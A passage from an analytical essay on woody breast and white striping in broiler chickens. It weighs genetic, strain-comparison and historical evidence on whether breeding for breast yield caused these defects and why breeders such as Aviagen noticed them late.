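| Aviagen line, Tennessee | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.10 |
| French experimental lines | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.42 |

The Aviagen figures are in standard deviations of the scores, while the French figure is in standard deviations of liability. If we use the converted heritability of 0.41 instead, the French figure falls to 0.34, which is still over three times the highest Aviagen figure. The heritability of yield is less of a problem, because earlier estimates cited in *Weighted gene co-expression network analysis identifies important modules and hub genes* range from 0.32 to 0.57, close to the values used here.

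For woody breast, the same calculation gives almost nothing in line A, 0.01 in line B and 0.07 in Tennessee.

An increase of 0.10 standard deviations per generation is small, but it adds up. Aviagen's records covered six generations in four years in Scotland and four in three years in Tennessee, or at least 13 generations per decade. If nothing else changed, striping in the Tennessee line would rise by about 1.3 standard deviations over a decade, and the average bird would then have ranked among the worst 10% at the start. At line A's rate, the increase would be only about 0.14 standard deviations.

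The calculation shows that a genetic correlation Aviagen describes as low to moderate could still matter a great deal over decades of breeding. The figures are not forecasts, because breeders select for many traits at once, which slows the change in each, and Aviagen now selects against the defects too. The heritabilities and correlations would also change over that time.

### What counts as non-genetic

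Bailey and colleagues attributed over 90% of the variation in woody breast to environmental or management factors. They concluded that finding the environmental triggers would be the most effective way to reduce it, but their method can't support that conclusion.

The 90% is what remains after the model accounts for additive genetic effects and maternal effects. It includes scoring mistakes, the information lost by sorting birds into three grades, and uncontrollable small accidents of development. It also includes genetic effects that parents don't pass on predictably, such as those that depend on a particular combination of genes.

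The model also removed most of the effects of farm management before calculating these percentages. It adjusted for each combination of hatching week, pen and group of parents, so it compared only birds that hatched in the same week and shared a pen, feed, temperature and ventilation. If a new feed had halved woody breast in every pen, the estimates would not directly show it. Management could still be very important, but to find out, researchers need to change it and count the affected birds.

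Bailey and colleagues and Alnahhas and colleagues both cite a 2012 experiment by Kuttappan's group in which birds on a high-energy diet grew heavier, had larger breasts and developed more white striping. The diet is an environmental cause, but it seems to have increased striping by promoting the same growth that breeders had selected for.

Better feed has much less effect on a bird without the genes to use it, as Havenstein and colleagues found with their 1957 strain. The disease may require both a rich diet and a fast-growing strain, in which case it makes little sense to ask what percentage of it each one caused.

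### Why low heritability does not clear past selection

Successful selection can reduce the genetic variance that heritability measures. Suppose each copy of a gene variant adds an amount *a* to breast yield and makes the muscle slightly more prone to damage. If a share p of the gene copies in a line are this variant, it contributes 2p(1 − p)a² to the genetic variance in yield. If selection raises p from 0.5 to 0.95, this contribution falls from 0.5a² to 0.095a², about a fifth of what it was. The average bird now has 1.9 copies instead of 1, so both its yield and its risk of damage are higher.

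Once every bird in the line has two copies of the variant, it no longer contributes to differences among them. Researchers who studied only that line would find no link between the gene and the defect, even if the gene had made the whole line more prone to it. They could see the effect only by comparing the line with birds that lacked the variant.

Lake and colleagues searched their birds' DNA for variants that affect body weight and found none, although body weight was clearly heritable. They suggest that decades of selection had already made the variants with large effects universal, leaving many with effects too small to detect. But their markers covered only about 28% of the genome, so they could easily have missed some with large effects.

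The argument that past selection is to blame assumes that the yield variants that became universal were more harmful than those that still vary. Yield is still quite heritable in every population in which researchers have measured it, so many variants that affect it have not become universal, and in line A these had almost no connection with woody breast. Nobody has shown that the universal variants were more harmful, though it is plausible, because selection tends to favour variants with large effects on yield first, and these might also have put the most strain on the muscle.

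Line A also covered only a small range of yields. The standard deviation was about 2 percentage points, so most birds were between 27% and 31%. Even if yield had no effect on the defects within that range, an increase from 20% to 29% could still be harmful.

The difference between Aviagen's two Scottish lines is much larger, and so are the differences in their defects:

| | Line A | Line B |
|---|---|---|
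| Breast yield | 29.4% | 21.7% |
| Age at slaughter | 47 days | 40 days |
| Weight at slaughter | 2.47 kg | 2.39 kg |
| Woody breast | 3.19% | 0.16% |
| White striping | 49.6% | 14.5% |

Lake and colleagues later quoted the woody breast rates in these lines as 0.16% to 0.39%, but the original table gives 3.19% for line A. Woody breast was therefore 20 times as common in the high-yield line as in the other.

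Bailey and colleagues acknowledge that the gap could indicate some role for yield. They give it little weight because the heritabilities and correlations were similar in the two lines. But similar heritabilities within two lines don't explain why the lines have different averages. Height could be equally heritable in two groups of children even if one group is shorter on average because of a poor diet.

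The difference in age is a better reason for caution. Woody breast becomes much more common with age, so line A's extra week could account for much of the gap. But birds usually get heavier as they age, and lines A and B weighed almost the same at slaughter. Line B had grown faster, so faster overall growth can't explain why line A had more woody breast. That leaves age, breast size (about 730 g compared with 520 g) and any other inherited differences between the lines. With only two lines, we can't separate their effects.

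### What gene mapping adds

If selection for yield caused the defects, some genetic variants that increase yield should also increase woody breast. Lake and colleagues compared nearly 200,000 DNA markers across their Cobb birds and found 28 locations linked to woody breast and six linked to white striping, most of them within a stretch of chromosome 5 about 8 million DNA letters long.

No single gene seems to cause either defect. The nine most important genome segments for woody breast together explained about 17% of its genetic variation, and the largest, on chromosome 30, explained 3%. This fits a trait that depends on many genes with small effects, although the markers' limited coverage may have hidden larger ones.

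The stretch of chromosome 5 also includes several places where earlier researchers had found signs of selective sweeps in two purebred male lines selected for breast growth and efficient use of feed. In a selective sweep, breeders strongly favour one variant and the DNA around it spreads too, leaving a region in which most birds are unusually alike.

The overlap is what we would expect if selection for a larger breast had also favoured variants that cause woody breast. A harmful variant could have spread because it increases breast growth itself or because it is close to another variant that does. Selection would have caused the harm in either case, but breeders could eventually separate the harm from the growth only if different variants cause them. Lake and colleagues say that telling which explanation is right would require sequencing the region in more detail.

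This evidence is preliminary. A region of 8 million DNA letters contains many genes, so the overlap could be a coincidence. An earlier French study of white striping, by Pampouille and colleagues, found no locations that passed its strictest test. Its three weaker signals were on other chromosomes, and none matched Lake and colleagues' results.

A recent study from China partly supports a different location. In *Integrative lipidomic and genomic analysis identifies key lipids for wooden breast*, Chen, Bai and colleagues (2026) looked for genetic variants linked to the levels of particular fats in the breast muscle of 312 male broilers from two pure lines. Three fats connected with woody breast were linked to the same region of chromosome 6, between 19.55 and 20.15 million DNA letters along. One of Lake and colleagues' markers for woody breast is at 19.64 million. The two teams may have used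 different versions of the chicken genome, so the positions might not match exactly.

Chen and colleagues tested one gene from this region, *MAPK8*, in young muscle cells. Increasing and reducing its activity had opposite effects on fat build-up and on genes involved in scarring, so it is a reasonable candidate for influencing how the disease develops. The experiments do not show that breeders favoured the gene when they selected for yield, and nobody has yet tested it in live birds.

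### Comparing commercial strains

Comparing strains avoids the main weakness of studying a single line, because strains can carry different variants even when each strain is uniform. In *Broiler genetics influences proteome profiles of normal and woody breast muscle*, Zhang, To and colleagues (2021) raised five commercial strains from three breeding companies in the same house on the same diet. They slaughtered 32 birds of each strain at eight weeks and counted a fillet as woody if it scored 2 or 3.

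The table below lists the strains in order of how much woody breast they had. The averages for all birds combine Zhang and colleagues' separate figures for normal and woody birds.

| Strain | Woody breast | Breast yield, all birds | Breast yield, normal birds | Live weight, all birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 87.5% | 23.0% | 19.1% | 3.93 kg |
| 2 | 68.8% | 21.9% | 20.9% | 3.69 kg |
| 1 | 61.3% | 20.5% | 19.8% | 3.98 kg |
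| 3 | 46.9% | 20.0% | 19.3% | 4.20 kg |
| 4 | 45.2% | 19.1% | 18.6% | 4.14 kg |

The strains ranked in the same order for woody breast as for breast yield. If the two were unrelated, the chance of this would be 1 in 120. Live weight didn't follow the same pattern, and the two heaviest strains had the least woody breast. Within each strain, birds with higher yields tended to have higher woody breast scores, with correlations of 0.40 to 0.50.

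The disease itself could explain part of this, because woody fillets are swollen and heavy. Comparing the yields of only normal birds partly checks for this, and four of the five strains stay in the same order. Strain 5 does not, but it had only four normal birds, which were much smaller than the rest of the strain (3.25 kg compared with 4.03 kg). Its low yield among normal birds may mean only that the smallest birds did not develop the disease.

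Swelling might also have helped selection spread the disease. A breeder who weighs fillets can't easily separate healthy muscle from extra fluid and scar tissue, so if swelling makes woody fillets heavier, selecting for weight would favour some birds because they were diseased. This could produce a genetic correlation between yield and woody breast even if a larger healthy muscle did no harm. Nobody seems to have tested how large this effect is.

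Other comparisons of commercial birds confirm that strains differ, but provide less evidence about the role of yield. *Effect of broiler genetics, age, and gender on performance and blood chemistry* reports average woody breast scores at 42 days of 2.80 for Ross birds and 2.25 for Cobb birds, on a scale from 1 to 9. The two strains had similar amounts of white striping. Because the study compared only two strains, any trait that differs between them could explain the difference in woody breast.

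### Slower-growing and unselected birds

If fast growth were the main cause, slower-growing strains should have much less woody breast. In *From coop to table* (2025), Składanowska-Baryza, Sell-Kubiak and colleagues raised two slower-growing Hubbard strains to 56 days, when the birds weighed about 3 kg. Aviagen's Tennessee line had reached that weight at 40 days. Of the 61 birds they examined for defects, 27 had woody breast, 15 had white striping and 51 had spaghetti meat. Access to pasture made no clear difference to woody breast or white striping.

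Slower growth didn't prevent the defects in these birds, but they still had large breast muscles, weighing about 680 g, or 23% of live weight. That yield is as high as that of the highest-yielding strain in Zhang and colleagues' trial. The experiment fits the idea that breast size matters more than growth rate. It included no fast-growing birds for comparison, so it can't show whether slower growth reduced the number or severity of cases.

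To defend Aviagen, Bailey and colleagues cite a trial that they report compared conventional with slower-growing broilers and found no harm to meat quality in the faster birds. Such a result can be evidence against fast growth as a cause, but it is evidence against breast yield only if the slower birds also had much smaller breasts.

The genetic correlations also point towards yield. In the French birds, white striping had a correlation of 0.68 with yield and 0.33 with body weight. In Tennessee, woody breast had a correlation of 0.41 with yield and 0.20 with weight. Lake and colleagues also found only weak correlations with weight at seven weeks (0.16 for woody breast and 0.09 for white striping). In the Scottish lines, however, the correlations with both weight and yield were small.

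Comparing modern birds with an unselected strain is the closest test of the effect of past selection, because genetic variants that all modern birds carry may be rare or absent in older ones. In a comparison with a 1950s strain, muscle damage grew steadily worse only in the modern birds. Together with the differences between commercial strains, this is strong evidence that breeding made broilers much more prone to severe disease. This evidence can't show which part of the breeding was responsible, because the old and modern birds differ in weight, appetite, breast yield and many other traits.

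The University of Alberta's 1978 strain could help separate the effects of growth and breast yield, because it was heavier than the 1957 strain but had no higher breast yield. Researchers could raise 1957, 1978 and modern birds together and examine their muscles both at the same age and at the same weight. If growth is the main cause, the 1978 birds should have clearly more damage than the 1957 birds. If breast yield is the main cause, the 1957 and 1978 birds should have similar damage, and most of the damage should appear in the modern birds.

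A cross between modern and unselected birds would test the role of genes more directly. Mating the first generation with each other would produce grandchildren with many different mixtures of the two strains' genes, so variants that all modern broilers carry would be present in some birds and absent in others. Researchers could then raise several hundred grandchildren in the same house and check whether the variants that increase breast yield also increase woody breast. If they mostly do, selection for yield caused much of the problem. If different variants are largely responsible for each trait, Aviagen's explanation would be much more convincing.

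## Did anyone foresee a failure of this kind?

Researchers partly foresaw this kind of failure. By 1990 they were warning that selection for fast growth was damaging turkeys' muscles, and in 2003 a group in Edinburgh made a similar argument about the breast muscle of broilers. None of them predicted that fillets would become hard, how many birds would develop the disease or when it would appear.

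### Deep pectoral myopathy

The earliest warning concerned the smaller breast muscle, which lies under the fillet and lifts the wing. *Degenerative myopathy of the deep pectoral muscle in the turkey* (1975) reports that people first noticed in 1967 that part of this muscle had died in some turkeys. Most of these turkeys were of breeding age. The disease seemed to depend on several genes, and it later appeared in broilers too.

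The muscle sits between the breastbone and the fillet, inside a tough sheath. When a bird flaps its wings, blood flows into the muscle and makes it swell, by as much as 25% according to Aviagen's *Deep Pectoral Myopathies*. Because the sheath barely stretches, the pressure inside it rises until it squeezes the blood vessels shut. The middle of the muscle then dies and eventually turns green, which is why people also call the condition green muscle disease.

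*Developmental and Maturational Aspects of Inherited Avian Myopathies* (Wilson, 1990) describes broilers whose muscles were pale, swollen and tense 15 minutes after a short bout of flapping, and had begun to degenerate within an hour. According to the MSD Veterinary Manual's *Deep Pectoral Myopathy in Poultry*, handling on a farm can make a bird flap enough to injure itself, and so can lameness, if the bird uses its wings to help it walk.

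Martindale, Siller and Wight (1978), in *Exercise-induced deep pectoral myopathy in broiler fowls and turkeys*, found that two short bouts of flapping severely damaged the deep pectoral muscle in all five turkeys tested, and in 73% of caged and 40% of penned hens from broiler breeding stock. None of six lightweight laying chickens developed the disease. Six is a small sample, but if these birds had been as susceptible as the penned hens, the chance of all six avoiding the disease would have been about 5%.

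Wilson also reports an experiment on turkeys from a line bred to be susceptible. At 20 weeks of age, some of the birds flapped their wings for about 40 seconds. Four weeks later, 28 of the 33 that had flapped had damaged muscles, compared with 1 of the 11 that had not. Among crosses between this line and a normal strain, flapping harmed only 1 of 32. So the disease usually required both an inherited weakness and a trigger.

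In 1985, W. G. Siller, who had worked on the 1978 experiment, called the disease a penalty of successful selection. Wild turkeys and older, less intensely selected strains apparently didn't get it. In a passage that Wilson quotes, Siller considered it obvious that the disease was "man-made". He was explaining an existing disease rather than predicting a new one, but anyone who accepted his explanation had reason to ask what an even larger breast might do to the rest of the muscle.

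The explanation could also have been falsely reassuring, because the fillet isn't in a rigid compartment. Aviagen describes loose connective tissue around it that moves easily as the muscle changes shape, and WATTAgNet's *Finding answers to green muscle disease* notes that most muscles have room to swell. If lack of space was the whole problem, the fillet should have been safe, unless it can outgrow its own sheath, as some researchers now suspect.

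Sosnicki and Wilson (1991), in *Pathology of Turkey Skeletal Muscle*, report that cases of the disease in turkeys fell dramatically after breeders selected against it and producers marketed birds before the age at which it appears. They give no figures for the decline.

In broilers, the disease became more common, or at least more visible, after 1990, as plants deboned more of their chickens. Kijowski, Kupiñska and colleagues (2009), in *Occurrence and characteristics of chicken breast muscles with DPM symptoms*, reported a growing number of cases in Poland and linked them to selection for heavy breasts. The undated WATTAgNet article, apparently from around 2010, puts the rate at about 0.7% of inner breast muscles in plants that process large broilers, and the loss to the American industry at $16 million a year. That loss is less than a tenth of the lowest common estimate for woody breast.

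Farmers can reduce the disease by keeping birds calm, especially after 35 days of age. In a small preliminary trial described in the same article, 12% of ordinary broilers developed it, compared with 20% of birds disturbed daily by caretakers and brighter lights, and 5% of birds herded over pipes twice a day. Regular exercise may have prepared the muscle for later flapping. *Muscle Abnormalities and Meat Quality Consequences in Modern Turkey Hybrids* (Zampiga, Soglia and colleagues, 2020) reports that by then the disease occurred only sporadically in commercial broilers and turkeys.

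### The turkey studies

Wilson's own research at the University of California, Davis, was on a different disease, focal myopathy. Turkeys with this condition had no trouble moving, but their breast and leg muscles had small, scattered areas of dying fibres that were visible under the microscope. Two scientists from Nicholas Turkey Breeding Farms took part in the work, and the company supplied material for it.

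The team compared three turkey lines selected for rapid growth with one unselected line. They weighed the birds and their muscles, examined the muscles under a microscope, and measured blood levels of creatine kinase, an enzyme that leaks out of damaged muscle. The faster the birds grew, the more damaged fibres and creatine kinase they had.

Sosnicki and Wilson later published an equation for the relationship in birds 12 to 16 weeks old:

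creatine kinase = 0.932 × body weight − 3.54

Weight is in kilograms and enzyme level in thousands of units. The equation gives 1.1 for a 5 kg turkey and 5.8 for a 10 kg turkey, so doubling the weight multiplies the enzyme level by about five. The correlation was very high, at 0.97, but it was calculated from group averages, which leave out differences between individual birds. Heavier birds within a line were also older, so the equation can't separate the effects of weight and age.

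Wilson suggested, as one possibility, that selection had created muscles that "outgrow their life-support systems". In Wilson's scenario, muscle fibres grow faster than their blood supply and connective tissue, and crowded pens give the birds little chance to exercise. The stress of being caught for slaughter then cuts off blood to small areas of muscle, and enzymes start to digest the fibres. The meat ends up with too little connective tissue and loses its normal texture.

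Wilson wrote that focal myopathy might matter as "a warning of problems to come" if breeders continued to select for rapid growth in the same way. Wilson advised the industry to start correcting the problem early, because changing a breeding programme takes time. In the meantime, changes in feed might limit the damage.

Sosnicki worked in the research department of Oscar Mayer, a meat company interested in the problem because some processed turkey breast was falling apart. Sosnicki and Wilson reviewed capillary measurements that Sosnicki and others had made in turkey muscle. The table shows the results for the pectoralis major. The last row is calculated from the first two.

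| | Normal muscle (23 samples) | Myopathic muscle (7 samples) |
|---|---|---|
| Capillaries per mm² | 839 | 457 |
| Capillaries per fibre | 3.43 | 3.01 |
| Average cross-section of a fibre | 0.0051 mm² | 0.0045 mm² |
| Fibres per mm² | 245 | 152 |

Myopathic muscle had 46% fewer capillaries per square millimetre than normal muscle, but only 12% fewer per fibre. The larger figure is weaker evidence of a poor blood supply than it seems, because most of the difference came from having fewer fibres in each square millimetre. Fat and connective tissue had probably replaced dead ones. The remaining fibres were also slightly smaller than normal, whereas fibres that had outgrown their blood supply should be unusually large. The largest fibres may have already died, but these measurements can't show that.

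A better test would compare fast-growing turkeys with slow-growing ones before any damage appears. Sosnicki and Wilson acknowledged that nobody had yet compared the two groups' capillaries. Zampiga and colleagues describe a later study of two fast-growing and two slow-growing turkey lines. The fast-growing birds had thicker fibres, but just as many capillaries for a given area of fibre. The capillary finding is evidence against the simplest version of Wilson's explanation, though thicker fibres could still run short of oxygen. Better experiments now support the case for hypoxia in broilers.

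Sosnicki and Wilson wrote that nobody had directly tested whether damaged fibres made the meat worse, and that it remained to be seen whether selection caused focal myopathy. Even so, they advised the industry that breeding and feeding turkeys for maximum growth might no longer be the best approach. They suggested selecting for better circulation, different muscle properties, and muscle that stayed healthy as it grew.

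### Similar damage in broilers

By the 1990s, researchers were finding signs of muscle damage in broilers too. Malcolm Mitchell and Dale Sandercock reported in 1994 that creatine kinase rose with age in commercial birds. *A comparison of skeletal muscle fibre growth in broiler and layer chickens*, by Cooke, Gilpin and colleagues, summarises Mitchell's 1999 warning that breeders had greatly improved the growth of broilers and turkeys, but that this might have led to more muscle disease, both spontaneous and caused by stress. Also in 1999, Michael Mahon proposed that very large muscle fibres in poultry might split because oxygen and nutrients had too far to travel through them.

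Mitchell and Mahon then supervised Cooke (2004), *Growth Associated and Stress-Induced Myopathies in the Domestic Chicken (Gallus domesticus)*, the most detailed early study of the problem in broilers. Cobb-Vantress, which breeds the Cobb 500, paid for the research. Cooke compared female Cobb 500 broilers with one of the company's pedigree lines and a commercial laying strain at eight ages between 5 and 25 weeks.

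At 25 weeks, breast fibres were 66 micrometres across in the broilers and 38 in the layers. Muscle damage was most common in the broilers, less common in the pedigree birds and rare in the layers. Dying fibres were already prominent in the pectoralis major of five-week-old broilers, but Cooke found none in the smaller muscle underneath. The proposed explanation, like Wilson's, was that the fibres had grown too fast for their capillaries and connective tissue.

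Cooke came close to describing early woody breast ten years before Sihvo and colleagues described the disease. The damage was in the breast muscle, at an age when many broilers go to slaughter. Cooke concluded that selection for growth had led to a marked muscle disease in broilers. *Skeletal muscle fibre growth and growth associated myopathy*, a 2006 journal paper, reports the same fibre measurements and suggests that selection may have pushed fibres to the largest size at which they can function.

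A short conference abstract from the group, *Differences in skeletal muscle fibre growth in broiler and layer* (2003), proposed that selection for breast yield had enlarged the breast fibres and that this might make broilers prone to muscle disease. Wilson had blamed growth in general, but breast yield now seems more important.

Not all of the group's results fit this explanation. MacRae (who had previously published as Cooke), Mahon and colleagues compared three pedigree lines in *A comparison of breast muscle characteristics in three broiler great-grandparent lines* (2007). The line with the lowest breast yield had the most creatine kinase, 1,368 units per litre compared with 995 and 982 in the other two. The three lines' muscles looked no different under the microscope.

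The average breast weights and yields match those of the unheated birds in Cooke's thesis, but there were only six of these per line, so this is weak evidence against a link with yield. MacRae and colleagues also found that larger breasts had more fibres rather than thicker ones. They advised breeders to select for the number of fibres a chick has at hatching, which might increase yield without making each fibre harder to supply.

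### How much of the failure did they predict?

The table compares what researchers wrote before 2010 with what later happened in broilers.

| Feature | Before 2010 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Selection for fast growth and large muscles | Selection was probably a major cause, with yield mattering more than growth |
| Muscle | Breast and leg in turkeys, mainly the outer breast muscle in young broilers | The outer breast muscle |
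| Direction | More problems if selection continued unchanged | The defects became common |
| Texture | Meat that loses its structure | Mostly hard fillets, with some that fall apart |
| Scarring | Very rare in broilers | Common in woody fillets from about five weeks |
| Number of birds | No forecast | Severe woody breast in about one bird in ten |
| Date | No forecast | First reports from 2009 to 2014 |

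The researchers were most accurate about the cause, which they identified from comparisons between selected and unselected birds. Such comparisons are still some of the best evidence. They were also right that the problem would be expensive. Wilson expected meat quality to matter more as companies processed more poultry, and much of the loss from woody breast does arise in processing.

The predictions were least accurate about texture. Meat with weak connective tissue and partly digested fibres would be soft and crumbly, so Wilson's scenario fits spaghetti meat better than woody breast. Sosnicki and Wilson did mention that some turkey breast was becoming tough and that these muscles had larger fibres, but they treated this as an existing fault in turkey meat. They expected focal myopathy to lead to meat that didn't hold together.

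Researchers also had little reason to expect scarring in broilers. Cooke cites a 1998 comparison of meat and laying chickens in which the meat birds had more damaged muscle fibres, but fibrosis or fat very rarely replaced them. The turkey studies had found both fibrosis and fat, so broilers seemed to have a milder form of the disease.

Turkeys, which prompted the first warnings about the outer breast muscle, have developed only one of the two main defects seen in broilers. Zampiga and colleagues examined 200 breasts from two modern turkey hybrids slaughtered at 20 weeks. About 99% had white striping, and roughly half were severely striped, but woody breast was negligible.

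None of these publications gave a testable forecast of fillet disease in broilers. Wilson's warning about continued selection didn't specify a date, threshold or number of birds, so almost any later muscle problem would have seemed to confirm it, and a long period without problems wouldn't have refuted it.

The researchers had enough data to make a testable forecast. For example, they could have predicted creatine kinase levels in the next, heavier generation of turkeys at 16 weeks, and then measured them. In broilers, they could have predicted the share of fillets with dying fibres at six weeks and checked it every few years as yield increased. A steady rise would have been a much clearer warning than a statement that selection might cause trouble.

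In 2012, the review *Muscle Growth and Poultry Meat Quality Issues* noted that muscle diseases had increased with growth rate and muscle size, but it still rated deep pectoral myopathy as the breast muscle disease with the greatest effect on the quality of the final product. The first scientific description of woody breast, which affects a different breast muscle, appeared two years later.

### Warnings that did not come true

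Several forecasts and worries in the old papers proved wrong or were never clearly confirmed, so citing only the predictions that came true would overstate how accurate the papers were.

The most explicit forecast for broilers came from WATTAgNet, which expected deep pectoral myopathy to become more common as breeders kept selecting for breast yield and companies raised heavier birds. Both trends continued, but ten years later Zampiga and colleagues described the disease as sporadic. A rate of 0.7% of muscles could also count as sporadic, so we can't be sure that the disease declined, but it clearly didn't become the industry's main muscle problem.

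Cooke made two predictions that now look wrong. The first was that traditional selection for growth might be almost fully exploited. The average broiler then weighed 2.2 kg at 42 days, but Aviagen's Tennessee line later averaged 3.03 kg at 40 days. The second was that fillets from commercial broilers should vary little in texture, because Cooke had found no differences among 36 birds from three Cobb pedigree lines. Those birds weighed only about 2.3 to 2.7 kg, and freezing the fillets could have softened any woody ones.

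Mitchell's 1999 warning was also only partly right. Mitchell predicted spontaneous muscle disease and more damage from stress. Earlier experiments had found such damage in broilers exposed to heat, but when Cooke exposed broilers to 30°C in humid air, signs of muscle damage in their blood rose about as much as in unheated birds. At 32°C, dying fibres increased slightly at most, and meat quality did not change. Cooke thought the heat might have been too mild, and suspected that catching and handling had harmed both groups.

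People also worried that faster growth would steadily worsen birds' legs and skin. Aviagen's birds became heavier without their legs getting weaker, and Bailey and colleagues cite evidence that contact dermatitis, a skin inflammation caused by wet litter, also declined as production improved. They add that American inspectors now condemn a smaller share of carcasses. These claims come from Aviagen's staff, but the problems do not seem to have grown in step with production.

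A reader of these warnings in 2005 would have had good reason to take the muscle research seriously. Several groups had found muscle damage in turkeys and chickens that looked healthy, and selected birds usually had more of it. But it would have been hard to predict that this problem would become so much more costly than the others.

Some of the warnings may have proved wrong only because people acted on them. Breeders selected against deep pectoral myopathy in turkeys and leg defects in broilers, so later improvements don't show that the original concerns were mistaken. To judge those forecasts, we would need to know what would have happened without that selection.

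## Why was it not caught before it became widespread?

Woody breast and white striping cost the poultry industry money, as Hoque and colleagues note. Researchers had also been publishing evidence of muscle damage for decades. So neither indifference alone nor a lack of warnings can explain why nobody stopped these conditions earlier.

The best-documented reason is that Aviagen, and probably its competitors, did not select against these defects until after they had begun to appear in processing plants. Reassuring research, the use of light birds in tests, divided incentives and the slow pace of breeding probably also contributed, but the evidence for these is less direct. There may also have been little to see until shortly before the defects became common.

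### What breeders measured, and when

Aviagen has published the dates when it began recording or selecting for many health traits. In the table, the last date comes from Aviagen's *Broiler Myopathies Handbook* and the others from Neeteson and colleagues.

| Trait | Since |
|---|---|
| Leg defects and hock burn (skin sores on the legs) | 1970s |
| Early signs of a leg bone disorder, by handheld X-ray | 1989 |
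| Blood oxygen, which reveals weak hearts and lungs | 1991 |
| Performance of siblings in less hygienic housing | 2000 |
| Sores on the soles of the feet | 2008 |
| White striping, woody breast and spaghetti meat | 2012 |

Aviagen says it had also selected against deep pectoral myopathy "for many years" before 2012, but gives no starting date. The company was therefore paying attention to muscle disease, but in the smaller muscle under the fillet.

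Its records show how narrow that attention was. In the Scottish dataset that Bailey and colleagues published in 2015, the high-yield line has 49,071 records each for breast yield and deep pectoral myopathy, a disease of the inner breast muscle, but only 42,578 for white striping and 41,702 for woody breast. So staff deboned and weighed about 6,500 breasts and checked the inner muscle for disease without scoring the outer muscle for white striping, and did the same for about 7,400 without scoring it for woody breast.

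The moderate-yield line has a similar gap, with about 14% of birds unscored for woody breast, most likely because scoring began partway through the four years of data. If the records were spread evenly over that time, the unscored birds would cover about the first seven months. Both lines also have slightly more scores for white striping than for woody breast, which would fit with staff having learned to score striping first. This is a guess from the totals, since scores could be missing for other reasons.

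Once Aviagen knew of the defects, it acted fairly quickly. It added woody breast to its breeding goal two years before the date usually given for the first scientific description. Bailey and colleagues plot breeding values for woody breast from 2011, but scoring may have begun after that, because a statistical model can estimate a bird's breeding value from relatives scored later.

The defects therefore went unnoticed mainly before 2012. Aviagen acknowledges that they may have existed before 2010 without anyone at the processing plants recognising them, but it has no earlier scores to check. These dates come from one company, so they don't show whether Cobb or Hubbard started scoring sooner.

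Official statistics would not have revealed the problem. In 2020, Bailey and colleagues reported that the share of American broilers condemned by inspectors had fallen from 2.65% to 0.54% over 30 years. They presented this as evidence of better carcass quality, but woody breast became common during the same period.

Condemnation rates don't reflect most cases because inspectors treat the defects as a problem of quality, not safety, so a chicken with two woody fillets can count as a healthy carcass. According to Aviagen, European authorities may require a plant to discard the whole carcass if a severe case also shows signs of inflammation, while authorities in Brazil and North America may only require it to trim off the affected parts.

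### Research that made larger muscles look safe

Meat scientists were studying the quality of chicken breast well before 2009, but they were mostly worried about other faults. In the 1990s they described breast meat that was pale, soft and watery, and other meat that was dark, firm and dry. They measured acidity, colour, water loss and the force needed to cut cooked meat.

The most reassuring results came from Le Bihan-Duval, Debut and colleagues (2008), in *Chicken meat quality*, who studied about 600 six-week-old birds from a line that Hubbard, another primary breeder, had selected intensively for growth and breast yield. They estimated genetic correlations between the weight of the breast muscle and several measures of quality:

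| Trait | Genetic correlation with breast weight |
|---|---|
| pH 24 hours after slaughter | 0.84 |
| Paleness | -0.55 |
| Water lost in storage | -0.65 |
| Water lost in thawing and cooking | -0.80 |
| Force needed to cut cooked meat | -0.60 |
| Size of muscle fibres | 0.76 |

By these measures, families with larger breasts had better meat: it was darker, held water better and was more tender. This was likely because larger breast muscles stored less glycogen, a form of sugar that muscle turns into lactic acid after death. Less glycogen meant less acid, and acidic meat holds water poorly. Berri, who co-wrote this paper, had proposed with other colleagues in 2007 that breast muscle stores less glycogen as it enlarges.

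Le Bihan-Duval and colleagues concluded that there was "no genetic conflict" between meat quality and quantity. The Poultry Site's *Study Shows Genetic Selection Improves Meat Quality* (2008) reported this conclusion to the industry the same month. The first report of white striping appeared the following year.

The results were probably correct for the birds in the experiment. Severely woody fillets lose more water in cooking, so the strong correlation between larger breasts and lower water loss would be surprising if many of the larger breasts had been woody. But the birds averaged only 2.1 kg and the heaviest weighed 3.0 kg, so the experiment could not show what would happen in larger birds.

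The methods were also poorly suited to finding woody breast. The researchers froze, thawed and cooked each fillet before testing its texture, and freezing and thawing makes woody fillets much softer. None of them reported pressing the fresh fillets.

The French team cut and stained thin sections of breast muscle from 592 birds and measured about 300 fibres in each. The paper reports the fibres' size but not how many were dying or regrowing. Counting damaged fibres on the same slides could have tested whether families with larger breasts also had more muscle damage.

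Breeders could even have made white striping more common while improving the recorded quality of the meat. Le Bihan-Duval and colleagues suggested that breeders use pH to select for better meat, though they warned that a very high pH could shorten its shelf life and make it less juicy. In the French lines that Alnahhas and colleagues later studied, a higher pH was associated with larger breasts and more white striping.

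Some evidence from this period was not reassuring. *Changes in muscle cell cation regulation and meat quality traits* (Sandercock, Barker and colleagues, January 2009) compared 12 purebred broiler lines with 12 laying lines and 10 traditional breeds. The broilers' meat was more acidic, with a pH of 5.69 compared with 5.87 in layers and 5.81 in traditional breeds. Within the Hubbard line, birds with larger breasts tended to have less acidic meat, but decades of selection seem to have made broiler meat more acidic overall, so a correlation within one modern line was again a poor guide to how selected and unselected birds differed.

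The broilers' meat was also more tender, needing 31 newtons to cut instead of about 36. This fitted the industry's expectation that the problem would be soft meat. In *Muscle Growth and Poultry Meat Quality Issues*, the 2012 review, Petracci and Cavani wrote that modern poultry was not tough and that the growing problem was meat so soft that it fell apart. They described white striping as very new and knew of no effect on the meat's eating quality. Anyone who relied on this research would have been watching for mushy fillets rather than hard ones.

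The same review cited work linking fast growth to muscle disease, but also a study of turkeys in which heavier birds with larger muscle fibres had no more damaged fibres than others. A breeder who wanted to know whether larger muscles were harmful would therefore have found conflicting evidence.

It is well documented that this reassuring research reached the industry. A Hubbard employee co-wrote the 2008 paper, so at least one breeding company knew the results directly. There is no evidence that these results led any company to decide against checking its fillets.

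### Test birds were lighter than many birds on farms

Woody breast becomes more common as birds get older and heavier, and Aviagen says the risk is higher above about 3 kg. Most of the birds that breeders and researchers examined were lighter than this.

| Birds | Age at slaughter | Average weight |
|---|---|---|
| Hubbard line, Le Bihan-Duval and colleagues | 42 days | 2.1 kg |
| Three pedigree lines, MacRae and colleagues | not given | 2.3 to 2.7 kg |
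| Aviagen's moderate-yield line, Scotland | 40 days | 2.4 kg |
| Aviagen's high-yield line, Scotland | 47 days | 2.5 kg |
| Aviagen's line in Tennessee | 40 days | 3.0 kg |
| Ross 708 birds in Aviagen's 2020 trial | 55 to 62 days | 4.3 to 4.6 kg |

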